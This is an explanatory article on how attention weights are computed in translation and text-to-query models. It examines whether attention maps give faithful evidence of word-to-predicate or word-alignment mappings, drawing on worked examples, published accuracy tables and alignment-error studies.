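# Attention weights as evidence of a learned word-to-symbol mapping, and the debate over attention as explanation

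## How a translation model computes attention weights

Attention is a neural network computation that combines information from several input positions in varying proportions. It spread through machine translation in the mid-2010s, and researchers soon used it in models that turn an English question into a database query. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one input position contributes, and the weights for one step add up to 1. An attention map is a grid of these weights, with input words on one side and output symbols on the other.

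A high weight in the grid, for example between the word "where" and a database symbol for location, suggests that the model has learned a word-to-symbol mapping, meaning that the word leads the model to produce that symbol across many different questions. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys this debate. Judging either claim requires knowing how the model computes the weights.

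### A question and its query

SPARQL is a language for querying data in a format called RDF. W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013) describes RDF as a directed, labelled graph. The points of the graph stand for things, and each arrow between two points has a label, called the predicate, that names a relation. DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, uses the predicate `dbo:location` for the arrow from a monument to the place where it stands.

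Yin, Gromann and Rudolph (2021), in *Neural Machine Translating from Natural Language to SPARQL*, compared eight translation models on pairs of English questions and SPARQL queries. One of their datasets, Monument, holds 14,788 such pairs about monuments in DBpedia, which a program generated from 38 hand-written templates. The template `Where is <A> ?` has a slot for a monument's name. Filled with the Carew Cross, a medieval stone cross in Wales, it gives the question "Where is Carew Cross ?" and this query (with the web address of the cross shortened to its prefix):

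```
SELECT ?x WHERE { dbr:Carew_Cross dbo:location ?x . }
```

The braces hold a pattern to match against the graph, and `?x` is a variable. The query finds every x such that the Carew Cross has location x. The question does not contain the word "location", so a model can only learn the connection from examples.

A translation model produces a flat sequence of symbols, or tokens, so Yin and colleagues rewrote each query by a few fixed rules. Prefixes and names join with an underscore, brackets and dots become words, and operators go into lower case. Applied to the Carew Cross, the rules give nine tokens:

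```
select var_x where brack_open dbr_Carew_Cross dbo_location var_x sep_dot brack_close
```

The third token, `where`, is a SPARQL keyword that opens the pattern. It is unrelated to the "Where" in the question, although the two look alike on an attention map. The sixth token, `dbo_location`, is the one of interest.

The model picks every output token from a fixed list, which has about 2,200 entries for Monument, and each monument's name is a single entry. Borroto, Cuteri and Ricca measured the effect of this in *Mitigating the impact of out of vocabulary words* by training an existing recurrent model on the dataset. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 on the usual test questions and 0.11 on 200 questions about monuments absent from training.

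### From the question to a weighted sum

The models here have an encoder, which turns the question into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which produces the query from them one token at a time. Early versions compressed the whole input into one vector of fixed length, and their output deteriorated on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept one vector per input word, and the decoder made a new combination of these vectors at every step. On English-to-French news text, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

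Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, which process the sentence word by word in opposite directions and update an internal state at each word. For each position $j$, the model joins the two states into a single vector $h_j$, called the annotation. The annotation at "Cross" therefore also contains some information about "Where" and "is", though it focuses strongly on "Cross" and its neighbours. An attention weight thus applies to a position in the sentence, and only loosely to the word at that position.

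The decoder has a state of its own, $s$, which depends on the target prefix: the tokens it has already produced. To produce token number $i$, the model first gives every input position a score by comparing the previous state with that position's annotation:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $v$ are parameters that the model learns in training. This is the additive form of attention, in effect a small neural network with one hidden layer. A softmax function then converts the scores into weights:

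$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The weights multiply the annotations, and the sum is the context vector:

$$c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The decoder computes its new state $s_i$ from the context vector, the previous state and the previous token, and then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This arrangement is cross-attention because the decoder's state determines the weights on the encoder's vectors. The target prefix also influences the output through the decoder's state, bypassing the weights at that step.

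Softmax never returns exactly zero, and the weights it produces for each output token always add up to 1. An attention map therefore shows weight on the question's tokens even for an output token such as `brack_open`, which has no counterpart in the question.

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scores. The simplest is the dot product, $e_{ij} = s_i^\top h_j$, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds the results. Their decoder updates its state before computing the score, so the score uses the current state $s_i$. The decoder then joins the context vector to that state, passes the pair through one more layer and applies a softmax over the vocabulary.

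### One row of weights by hand

Suppose the decoder has produced `select var_x where brack_open dbr_Carew_Cross` and is about to produce the sixth token. Real annotations are long (2,000 numbers each in Bahdanau and colleagues' model), but this example uses two numbers per annotation for simplicity, and all its values are invented. The decoder's state is (2, 1), and each annotation's score is its dot product with that state.

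| Input word | Annotation (invented) | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.563 |
| is | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.207 |
| Carew | (0.5, −1) | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Cross | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.126 |
| ? | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.028 |

The score for "Where" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and its exponential is 7.389. The exponentials of all five scores add up to 13.124, so the weight for "Where" is 7.389 / 13.124 = 0.563. Multiplying each annotation by its weight and adding the results gives a context vector of about (0.57, 0.22), which the rest of the decoder takes as input. If the decoder then produces `dbo_location` as the most probable token, the five weights become the row for `dbo_location` in the attention map.

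The model computes the weights before it chooses a token, using only the state and the annotations. If the later layers had produced a different predicate, the row in the picture would have the same five numbers under a different label.

### What a transformer changes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrent networks with self-attention. In self-attention, positions in the same sequence use information from one another. Cross-attention still connects the decoder to the encoder's output.

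In the recurrent models an annotation does two jobs, since it enters the score and is also the thing that the weights add up. The transformer separates them. It multiplies each encoder output by one learned matrix to get a key, which serves for scoring, and by another to get a value vector, which carries the content passed on. The decoder supplies a third kind of vector, confusingly called a query (no relation to a SPARQL query). With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is:

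$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. Dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores push nearly all the weight onto one position, which makes the gradients very small during training. If the scores in the example were eight times bigger, "Where" would receive 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 components, so they divided the scores by 8. The weights multiply value vectors, which can differ in magnitude, so a position with a large weight may still contribute little if its value vector is small.

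The original model also runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every attention layer, each with its own matrices. The decoder has six layers, so one translation produces 48 cross-attention maps, whereas the recurrent model of Bahdanau and colleagues produces one. Self-attention adds 48 more in the encoder and 48 in the decoder. To present a single attention map for such a model, a researcher must choose one head or average over several, and different choices can give quite different maps.

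### Why the weights came to look like an alignment

Bahdanau and colleagues drew their maps with the English words along one axis and the French words along the other, and shaded each cell from black for 0 to white for 1. Luz and Finger (2018) trained a recurrent model with attention to write queries. The maps in their paper, *Semantic Parsing Natural Language into SPARQL*, use the opposite shading, with darker cells for stronger links. With this shading, the row computed above would show a fairly dark cell at "Where", a paler one at "is" and not much else.

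Translation systems normally train on translated text that is matched only sentence by sentence. A word alignment, which links source words to the target words they correspond to, has to come from people or from a statistical tool that infers it from the sentence pairs. Bahdanau and colleagues called their weights a soft alignment by analogy. A hard alignment of "the man" with "l'homme" ties "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", but choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" requires looking at the noun. Soft weights can fall on both English words at once. They also vary smoothly with the parameters, so the alignment component can be trained together with the rest of the model.

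Bahdanau and colleagues also proposed treating $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that output word $i$ translates input word $j$, which makes the context vector an expected annotation, averaged over possible alignments. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution. But the training objective rewards only correct translations, and training included no example alignments. Treating the weights as probabilities of correspondence is therefore an interpretation, and the support for it in 2014 was a visual inspection of four sentences. The attention maps for those sentences looked sensible, and the model correctly reversed the word order when it translated "European Economic Area" into French. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) still list soft alignment among the things attention provides "for free".

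### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the invented row above, the heavy weight on "Where" is plausible because any English speaker would look there for a hint of location. If the model produces `dbo_location` because of something else in the question, or because of the tokens it has just written, the row is unfaithful. A row with most of its weight on the question mark would look absurd but might still be faithful.

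Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help users, because the better-looking ones accompany correct answers, but users would learn nothing from them about how the system works, so human approval cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that claims that a model is interpretable by design, including those made for attention models, need to be tested. Because any explanation simplifies, they expect no method to pass every test and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs.

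Testing attention weights requires comparing them with something else, usually other attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input word contributed to an output. In this example, the two simplest attributions both start from the probability of `dbo_location` at the sixth step, with the target prefix held fixed.

The gradient measures how much that probability moves when a word's vector changes by a tiny amount. It has one component for each number in the vector, and researchers often use its length as the word's score.

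In erasure, researchers remove the word, run the model again and record the change in probability. If the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.40 without "Where" (invented figures again), the word would score 0.55. Erasing a word differs from setting its attention weight to zero because the encoder also runs again on the shortened question, which changes the annotations of the remaining words.

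## The claim that an attention map links a word to a query predicate

In the attention map that Luz and Finger printed in 2018, the darkest cell for the symbol `p:has_city` is at the word "cities", and they concluded that the two correspond. They went further than most researchers who publish such maps by building a dictionary from attention weights and using it to train new models. The accuracy of those models gives some idea of how good the dictionary was.

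### A dictionary built from attention weights

Luz and Finger used Geo880, a benchmark of 880 English questions about US geography. Each question comes with a query in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language. Luz and Finger rewrote all the queries by hand in SPARQL. Their model is an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, with the kind of attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced.

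Such a model needs a vector for every English word and every query symbol. For the English words, Luz and Finger used GloVe vectors, which come from word counts in large text collections and place words with similar uses close together. No comparable collection exists for symbols like `p:has_city`, so they borrowed vectors from English. They first trained a model with random vectors for the query symbols and collected its attention weights in a table $\Lambda$, with one row per English word and one column per query symbol. For each symbol $t_j$ they then looked up the word with the largest entry in its column:

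$$i^* = \arg\max_i \Lambda_{ij}$$

Finally, Luz and Finger gave each symbol the GloVe vector of the word paired with it and trained a new model, in which `p:has_city` has the vector for "cities". They give no formula for combining the maps of single sentences into $\Lambda$, although the choice affects the result. A sum favours common words, while an average can pair a symbol with a word that occurs only once, because of a single high weight.

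They compared these vectors with random vectors and with two kinds computed from the queries alone. One kind came from counts of which queries contain each symbol, and the other came from a small neural language model. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model produced a correct query, at three hidden-state sizes.

| Vectors for query symbols | 100, no attention | 100, attention | 200, no attention | 200, attention | 400, no attention | 400, attention |
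|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.68 | 37.50 | 36.36 | 47.73 | 51.14 | 62.50 |
| Counts in queries | 31.89 | 40.91 | 38.67 | 51.14 | 54.55 | 64.77 |
| Language model on queries | 28.40 | 35.23 | 32.95 | 45.45 | 42.04 | 60.23 |
| Dictionary from attention | 38.63 | 54.55 | 54.55 | 67.04 | 64.77 | 78.40 |

The dictionary beats random vectors in every column, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Luz and Finger report using tenfold cross-validation, which would test all 880 questions. However, 22 of the 24 accuracies are whole multiples of 1/88, as they would be with a single test set of 88 questions. If that was the test set, the 47.73% and 67.04% at size 200 correspond to 42 and 59 correct queries. A gap of 17 questions is probably more than sampling noise, but the gaps between random vectors and those based on counts are only one to three questions.

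### What the gain in accuracy shows

The dictionary clearly contained something useful, but it is less clear that this was the pairing of each predicate with the right word, because replacing random vectors with the dictionary changed several things at once. The query symbols received vectors with a structure learned from a lot of text, and the questions and queries now shared one set of vectors. Both changes could help even if many of the pairs were wrong.

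Luz and Finger matched SPARQL keywords such as `SELECT`, `FILTER` and `ORDER` directly to the English words they resemble, and used the attention table only for the remaining symbols. Keywords occur in every query, so part of the gain may come from these direct matches rather than from attention.

Luz and Finger did not test the obvious control, a shuffled dictionary. It would leave the keywords unchanged but give each predicate the GloVe vector of an unrelated English word, so `p:has_city` might get the vector for "height". If accuracy stayed near 67%, the pairing of predicates with related words would be irrelevant. If it fell to around 48%, the pairing would account for most of the gain.

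A dictionary made without attention would have been another useful control. The sample queries in their paper use `p:river` for a question about rivers and `p:highest_point` for one about "the highest point", so a program that compared spellings could have found these pairs. Counting which words and symbols occur together in the training data might have found many of the other pairs.

The dictionary also helped models that have no attention weights, raising accuracy from 51.14% to 64.77% at size 400. For them it was an outside resource, much as a dictionary written by a person might be. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore show only that attention weights reflect which words and symbols belong together in the data. Accuracy cannot show whether the first model relied on "cities" when it produced `p:has_city`.

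### Maps of logical forms

Luz and Finger modelled their network on the one that Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, used to translate English into logical forms, which are formulas built from predicates. One of their datasets contains the same 880 geography questions. For "what is the population of the state with the largest area?", the correct formula is:

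```
(population:i (argmax $0 (state:t $0) (area:i $0)))
```

Dong and Lapata printed four greyscale attention maps, with coloured rectangles around the words and predicates they regarded as aligned. They concluded that attention "can successfully model the correspondence between sentences and logical forms", including cases where the order differs or several words go with one predicate. The rectangles make the maps easier to read, but they draw the eye to the cells that fit the claimed alignment.

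Dong and Lapata also used accuracy as supporting evidence. Adding attention to their basic model raised accuracy from 72.9% to 84.6% on the geography questions, from 77.9% to 87.1% on queries about job listings and from 75.7% to 84.2% on queries about flights. They wrote that this underlines the importance of soft alignments. But the gains show only that access to every input position helps the decoder, whether or not the dark cells fall in places that make sense to a reader.

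They also cautioned that the vector at each position encodes context as well as the word, a caveat that later papers often leave out. Their encoder reads each question in reverse, in a single direction, so the vector at a word carries information only about that word and the words that follow it in the original question. By the time the network reaches "population" in the example above, it has already processed "area", "largest" and "state". A dark cell between "population" and `population:i` could therefore reflect information from any of these words.

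### Four claims that one dark cell may suggest

People may mean different things when they say that a map "links" a word to a predicate. The table separates four claims about "cities" and `p:has_city` and gives the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At that step, the decoder read mostly from the position of "cities". | The attention weights, together with the vectors they multiply |
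| The output depended on that position. | A change to the vector at that position, with everything else held fixed, that lowers the probability of `p:has_city` |
| The output depended on the word "cities" and not on context stored at its position. | Swapping "cities" for another word changes the predicate, while changing the words around it does not |
| The model holds a general mapping from "cities" to `p:has_city`. | The same swaps work in new kinds of sentence |

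Only the claim about where the decoder read is close to what an attention map shows. The weights are not quite enough to establish even that claim, because the size of the vectors they multiply also matters.

Showing that the output depends on a position requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state to measure its effect on the output. The decoder has other sources of information, above all the target prefix. Suppose that most training queries about Colorado ask for its cities. Once the decoder has written `?colorado`, it could produce the city predicate with high probability whatever the context vector contains. A high attention weight on "cities" would then make no difference to the output. A word can also affect the output when its own attention weight is low, because information about it can reach the decoder through a neighbouring position.

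One could test whether the word itself matters by changing "cities" to "rivers" in "what are the cities of the state with the highest point?" and checking whether the query now returns rivers. This would be good evidence about the word but weaker evidence about its position, because the vectors at the other positions also change, as they do in erasure. Replacing only the vector at that position with the one from the "rivers" sentence would separate the position's effect from the word's.

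Each entry in Luz and Finger's dictionary is meant to hold for every sentence. They derived the entries from where the decoder attended, pooled over the training questions. Pooling makes an entry less likely to reflect an accident in a single sentence, but it adds no information about what the output depended on. Any such mapping also covers only what appears in the training data. Hirigoyen, Zouaq and Reyd (2022), in *A Copy Mechanism for Handling Knowledge Base Elements*, note that models translating English into SPARQL could not handle predicates absent from training.

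A general mapping does not require a dark cell either. If an encoder passed the information about "cities" to the position of the question mark, the model could translate the word correctly in every new sentence even though its attention maps looked like nonsense.

### Why template data cannot separate the words

The data can make it impossible to tell which word a predicate depends on. Soru, Marx and colleagues (2017), who created the Monument dataset, give this as one of their templates:

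```
where is <A> located in? -> select ?a where { <A> dbo:location ?a }
```

The target was 600 questions per template, though the finished dataset averages about 389. Every question from the template above contains "where", "is", "located" and "in", and every one of its queries contains `dbo:location`. Within the template, all four words therefore predict the predicate equally well. A model could rely on "located", on "where", on both, or on the presence of a word after the monument's name, and it would be right every time. The training objective doesn't favor any of these rules, so the dark cell in the attention map could appear at any of the words.

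Only a contrast between templates can separate the roles of "where" and "located". The template `Where is <A> ?` asks for the same predicate without "located", so the word is not always necessary, but a model could still rely on it whenever it appears. Settling the role of "where" would require questions in which "where" leads to a different predicate, and a set of 38 templates has room for few such contrasts.

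Testing on held-out questions does not help much, because a random split puts the same templates into the training and test sets with different monuments filled in. When Yin and colleagues cut the training share from 80% to 50% of the dataset, BLEU scores fell by only one or two points on average, which they attributed to the small variation in sentence structure. A model with no attention map can evidently translate these questions just as well. On the original split, their two-layer LSTM scored 80.28 BLEU without attention and 80.58 and 80.03 with two versions of it.

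The result was very different on DBNQA, a dataset of 894,499 pairs with many more templates. There, attention raised the same network's BLEU score from 65.92 to 89.87 and 91.50, and the share of exactly correct queries from 0% to 63% and 69%. Attention clearly helps on varied data, but the gain might come largely from the names of people and places, which make up much of DBNQA's vocabulary, and less from predicates.

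Soru and colleagues tried one question that fits no template, "where are the 3 northernmost monuments located in?". The model combined `dbo_location` with an instruction to sort by latitude, which it must have learned from another template. It also used one variable for both the latitude and the location, so the query needed repair. This is a small piece of evidence that something the model learned carried over to a new sentence. But "where", "located" and "in" all appear in the question, so we cannot tell from this example which of them produced the predicate.

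In a follow-up paper, *Neural Machine Translation for Query Construction and Composition*, Soru, Marx and colleagues (2018) describe the templates as the source of alignments between questions and queries. Each alignment pairs a whole question with a whole query. The data contain no links between single words and symbols, so any such links in an attention map come from the model or from the person looking at it.

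A more recent experiment found a model exploiting regularities of this kind. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write SQL, the query language of ordinary relational databases, from a request and a schema that lists the available tables and columns. In the simplest version of the data, rigid templates repeat the schema's names exactly in the request, so a model can take each name from either place. By replacing names in the request or the schema, Harrasse and colleagues found that a two-layer model took table names from the schema and column names from the request. The model's accuracy on normal inputs could not have revealed this, because the two sources always agree there. Harrasse and colleagues then made versions of the data with synonyms, in which a model has to match "earnings" in the request to a column called `salary`.

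### Maps published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still describe attention in terms of links. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that write SQL, groups together attention mechanisms that "explicitly connect" words to tables and columns. Researchers also read attention maps this way in relation extraction, where a model finds statements in a text and labels them with relations much like query predicates.

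*SMARTe* (Tan and Kok, 2025) presents a relation extractor in which each prediction has its own attention weights over the sentence. In one example, the model predicts the relation `/business/person/company` between "Weinstein" and "Films", and the weights concentrate on those two names and on "founders". Tan and Kok take this as a sign that the model has inferred a link between "founders" and the relation. They report similar patterns for "coach", "chef" and "president".

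Their other examples weaken that reading. For relations between places, most of the weight falls on one place name, and Tan and Kok suggest that the model recognises a fact from its training data instead of inferring it from the sentence. For rare relations such as ethnicity, the model predicts the right relation but the maps are incoherent. The model can therefore predict correctly without a sensible map, and the sensible map for "founders" needs support from another test.

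The word with the highest weight can also differ between attention maps of the same sentence. *The Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Model Based on Span and Interactive Fusion Representation* (2025) presents maps for a sentence about the killing of Abraham Lincoln. When the vectors for entities (the people and things mentioned) determine the weights, "assassinate" gets the highest weight, which the paper connects with a "kill" relation. When the vectors for relations determine the weights, the names of Booth and Lincoln get high weights. The second map alone would give little reason to conclude that the model had linked a verb to a relation.

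In the most thoroughly measured example, *AttnLink*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used attention inside large language models to find the database columns that a question requires. They put the question, the schema and a list of candidate columns into one prompt and told the model to copy out a single relevant column name. They then took the attention weights from the last position of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and ranked the columns by the weight on their names. Many attention heads were of little use for this, so they chose the best one using 400 training examples with known correct columns.

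With Qwen3.5-9B and no further training, this ranking reached a mean average precision of 92.27% on Spider, a standard benchmark, and 79.84% on the harder BIRD. The measure is 100% when every needed column ranks above all the others. A separate model built for ranking text reached 89.68% and 71.75%. The same head performed best on both benchmarks and on a third, which is much better evidence of a regularity across contexts than an attention map of one sentence.

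Song and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for putting weight on the correct columns, which raised the scores to 99.22% and 95.95%. A 2020 paper, *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, had similarly trained attention to match links that people had marked, such as "who" with a column called "athlete". After such training, the weights match the correct links because the model was trained to produce that match.

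Song and colleagues call attention an "operational rather than causal" signal, meaning they use it to rank columns without claiming it explains the model's output. Their measurements come from a prompt that asks for a column name and forbids SQL, so the results don't show whether the same head matters when the model writes a query.

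## How well attention weights match word alignments

Translation between human languages allows a stricter check on attention maps than translation into queries, because annotators have marked the word alignments for several hundred sentence pairs. Researchers can count how often the word pairs they extract from the attention weights match the annotators' pairs. Agreement ranges from almost none to roughly the accuracy of dedicated alignment software, depending on the model, the layer and the extraction method.

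### From a grid of weights to an error rate

A human word alignment consists of links that are either present or absent, so researchers must first turn the attention weights into links. They usually link each output word to the input word with the highest weight. In a transformer, they typically average the weights across the heads of one layer before doing this.

The annotators aligned one particular translation, which the model might not produce. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes the standard solution, forced decoding. At every step, the researcher adds the next word of the given translation to the target prefix, even if the model would have chosen a different one.

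Take the sentence "the man has left" and its French translation "l'homme est parti", counting "l'" as a word. The weights here are invented:

| Output word | the | man | has | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l' | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| homme | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| est | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| parti | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The rule links both "l'" and "homme" to "man", "est" to "has", and "parti" to "left". To score these links, researchers use the alignment error rate (AER). Annotators mark some links as sure and others, on which reasonable people might differ, as merely possible. If $A$ is the set of extracted links, $S$ the set of sure links, and $P$ the set of possible links including the sure ones, then:

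$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose the annotators marked the–l', man–homme and left–parti as sure links and has–est as a possible link. Two of the four extracted links are in $S$ and three are in $P$, so the AER is 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.286, or 28.6%. A perfect alignment scores 0%. Leaving out a possible link is not penalized, so the three sure links alone would also score 0%.

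The only wrong link in the example is between "l'" and "man". But Bahdanau and colleagues noted that attending to "man" is a sensible way to choose the French article. The rule also discards the weight of 0.40 on "the", which was only slightly lower than the weight on "man". Li points out that annotators cannot be expected to assign precise numerical weights to pairs of words, so a human standard for the weights themselves is hardly feasible.

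### Agreement in recurrent models

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of recurrent models with word links from fast-align, a statistical alignment tool. They ran fast-align on each input sentence and the model's own translation. The match score is the percentage of output words whose highest attention weight falls on the input word that fast-align linked to them. The probability mass score adds up the weight on the linked words. If fast-align found all four of the annotators' links in the French example, the match score would be 75% and the probability mass score 59%.

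| Translation direction | Match score | Probability mass |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

Five of the six models agree with fast-align on about three quarters of the words. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to errors by fast-align, since Li lists an alignment error rate of 27.0% for it on German and English.

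In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, however, all the attention links appear to be off by one position, although the model translated well. A dictionary built from these links would have nearly every entry wrong. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, but they had seen equally large divergence with other training data, so the mismatch was probably not an accident of a single training run. The decoder may have used information from a neighbouring annotation, because each annotation also encodes the words around it.

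In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) compared attention weights with human alignments of 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent models, one with the dot-product attention of Luong and colleagues and one that also fed the result of each attention step into the next. The second model had a much lower alignment error rate (AER), 37% against 60%, and a higher BLEU score on the same sentences, 27.18 against 23.85. GIZA++, an older statistical aligner, had an AER of 31%, but later studies report about 18% for it on the same test set, so this comparison makes attention look better relative to GIZA++ than it should.

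The better translator was also the better aligner, so it would be natural to conclude that good translation depends on good alignment. To check this word by word, Ghader and Monz defined an attention loss for each output word $i$:

$$L_{\text{attention}}(i) = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on input word $j$. If the annotators linked the output word to $n$ input words, $a_{ij}$ is $1/n$ for each of those words and 0 for the others. In the French example, the loss is 0.22 for "homme", which has a weight of 0.80 on the right word, and 0.92 for "l'". The paper compared this attention loss with the word prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next word.

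Attention was closest to the human alignment links for nouns, and the average attention loss was almost twice as high for verbs as for nouns. Yet on average the model predicted verbs better than nouns. A higher attention loss tended to go with a higher prediction loss for nouns, but the correlation was low for verbs.

Ghader and Monz also measured how much of the attention fell on linked words. The share was 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs, 45% for determiners and pronouns, and 36% for particles. Annotators linked verbs to 1.2 words on average and nouns to 1.1, so extra links do not explain why attention is more spread out for verbs. When the model produced a verb, 16% of the attention on unlinked words went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each to subjects, objects and auxiliary verbs. All of these could help the model choose a verb or its form. Punctuation received another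 14%, which is harder to explain this way.

They concluded that a model needs to attend to other words in order to translate verbs. A correlation cannot establish that, because verbs might be easier to predict for unrelated reasons, such as a target prefix that leaves few options. But the results do show that a model can predict a word well even when its attention matches the human links poorly. In queries, a predicate often corresponds to a verb or to a phrase such as "is located in", so the figures for nouns may overstate how well attention matches alignments for predicates.

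### Two ways to read a transformer's grid

Transformers at first seemed to align words badly. Statistical tools were still the usual choice for word alignment when Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to produce alignments along with translations in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*. Their best result from ordinary attention weights was an alignment error rate (AER) of 32.6% on German and English, from the fifth of six decoder layers.

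Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* that much of the error came from labelling the rows of the grid with the wrong words. At each step, a decoder takes in the word it has just produced and predicts the next one. In the French example, it takes in "homme" at one step and predicts "est". The usual reading assigns the weights from this step to "est", but Chen and colleagues assigned them to "homme".

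The model computes the weights before it chooses a word, so two good translations that first diverge at a certain step have the same weights at that step. If their next words correspond to different input words, the usual reading must be wrong for at least one of them. The chosen word becomes part of the decoder's input at the next step and can influence the weights there.

They also trained small networks to recover words from the decoder's internal states. These networks recovered the word just fed in more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the predicted word at most 83.5% of the time.

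The table compares the alignment error rates (AER) of the two readings with those of statistical aligners. All figures are percentages, calculated after merging the links from two models or aligners that work in opposite directions.

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast-align | 25.7 | 12.1 | 31.8 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Attention, predicted word, layer 5 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
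| Attention, word just fed in, layer 3 | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Attention, predicted word, all layers averaged | 39.8 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Attention, word just fed in, all layers averaged | 45.5 | 55.1 | 65.3 |

With the right row and layer, attention weights align words about as well as GIZA++ on these languages. They did slightly worse on Chinese and English, with an alignment error rate of 20.2% against 18.5% for GIZA++.

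Part of this success comes from merging the alignments of two models. The procedure keeps the links on which both models agree and adds some neighbouring links, which removes many of the mistakes in a single model's attention map. Before merging, the two models had error rates of 16.1% and 17.1% on French and English, while GIZA++ had about 7% in each direction.

The choice of layer matters even more. When Chen and colleagues assigned the weights to the word just fed in, the German-to-English error rates for layers 1 to 6 were 31.5%, 22.7%, 20.9%, 55.7%, 80.5% and 81.5%. The upper layers have high error rates largely because their attention already corresponds to the word the model is about to predict. The best links came from layer 3 for words just fed in and from layer 5 for predicted words. Averaging all the layers mixes the two patterns.

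The layers' roles also changed during training. Layer 4 first aligned the word just fed in and later shifted towards the predicted word, while layer 6 became worse at aligning predicted words near the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 5 already aligned predicted words, so layer 6 could collect other information.

Trying every layer and keeping the one that best matches human alignments inflates the score. Chen and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers without human alignments. They compared all 36 pairs of layers from the two models, which translate in opposite directions, and kept the pair whose alignments agreed best, which was layer 3 in both. A similar procedure for queries would need a second model that translates queries back into questions.

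### Alignment heads in large language models

Most large language models have no separate encoder, so they have no cross-attention. The source sentence and its translation form one sequence, and self-attention carries information between them. Researchers who want an alignment must choose among many attention heads, as Song and colleagues did when they used attention to find database columns.

*Salute the Classic* (2024) reports a negative result for the language model Llama2-7B. The researchers trained the model further on translation, then averaged its attention weights over all 32 layers for the German sentence "Heute gehe ich in den Park" and its English translation. Nearly every English token had its highest weight on the German word "in", and they concluded that extracting alignments from such weights is not feasible. But one sentence is little evidence, and averaging over layers hid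 good alignments in Chen and colleagues' much smaller transformers.

The results are very different for single heads. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a small set of heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every language model they studied. Mostly the same heads were active across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation performance, while removing random other heads had little effect. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also used interventions to find the components that matter for translation, including some heads that focus on source-language tokens.

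This is stronger evidence than a match with human links, because the researchers changed the model and measured the effect. But removing a head removes everything it passes on for every word, so the experiment cannot show that a single dark cell led the model to produce a particular word.

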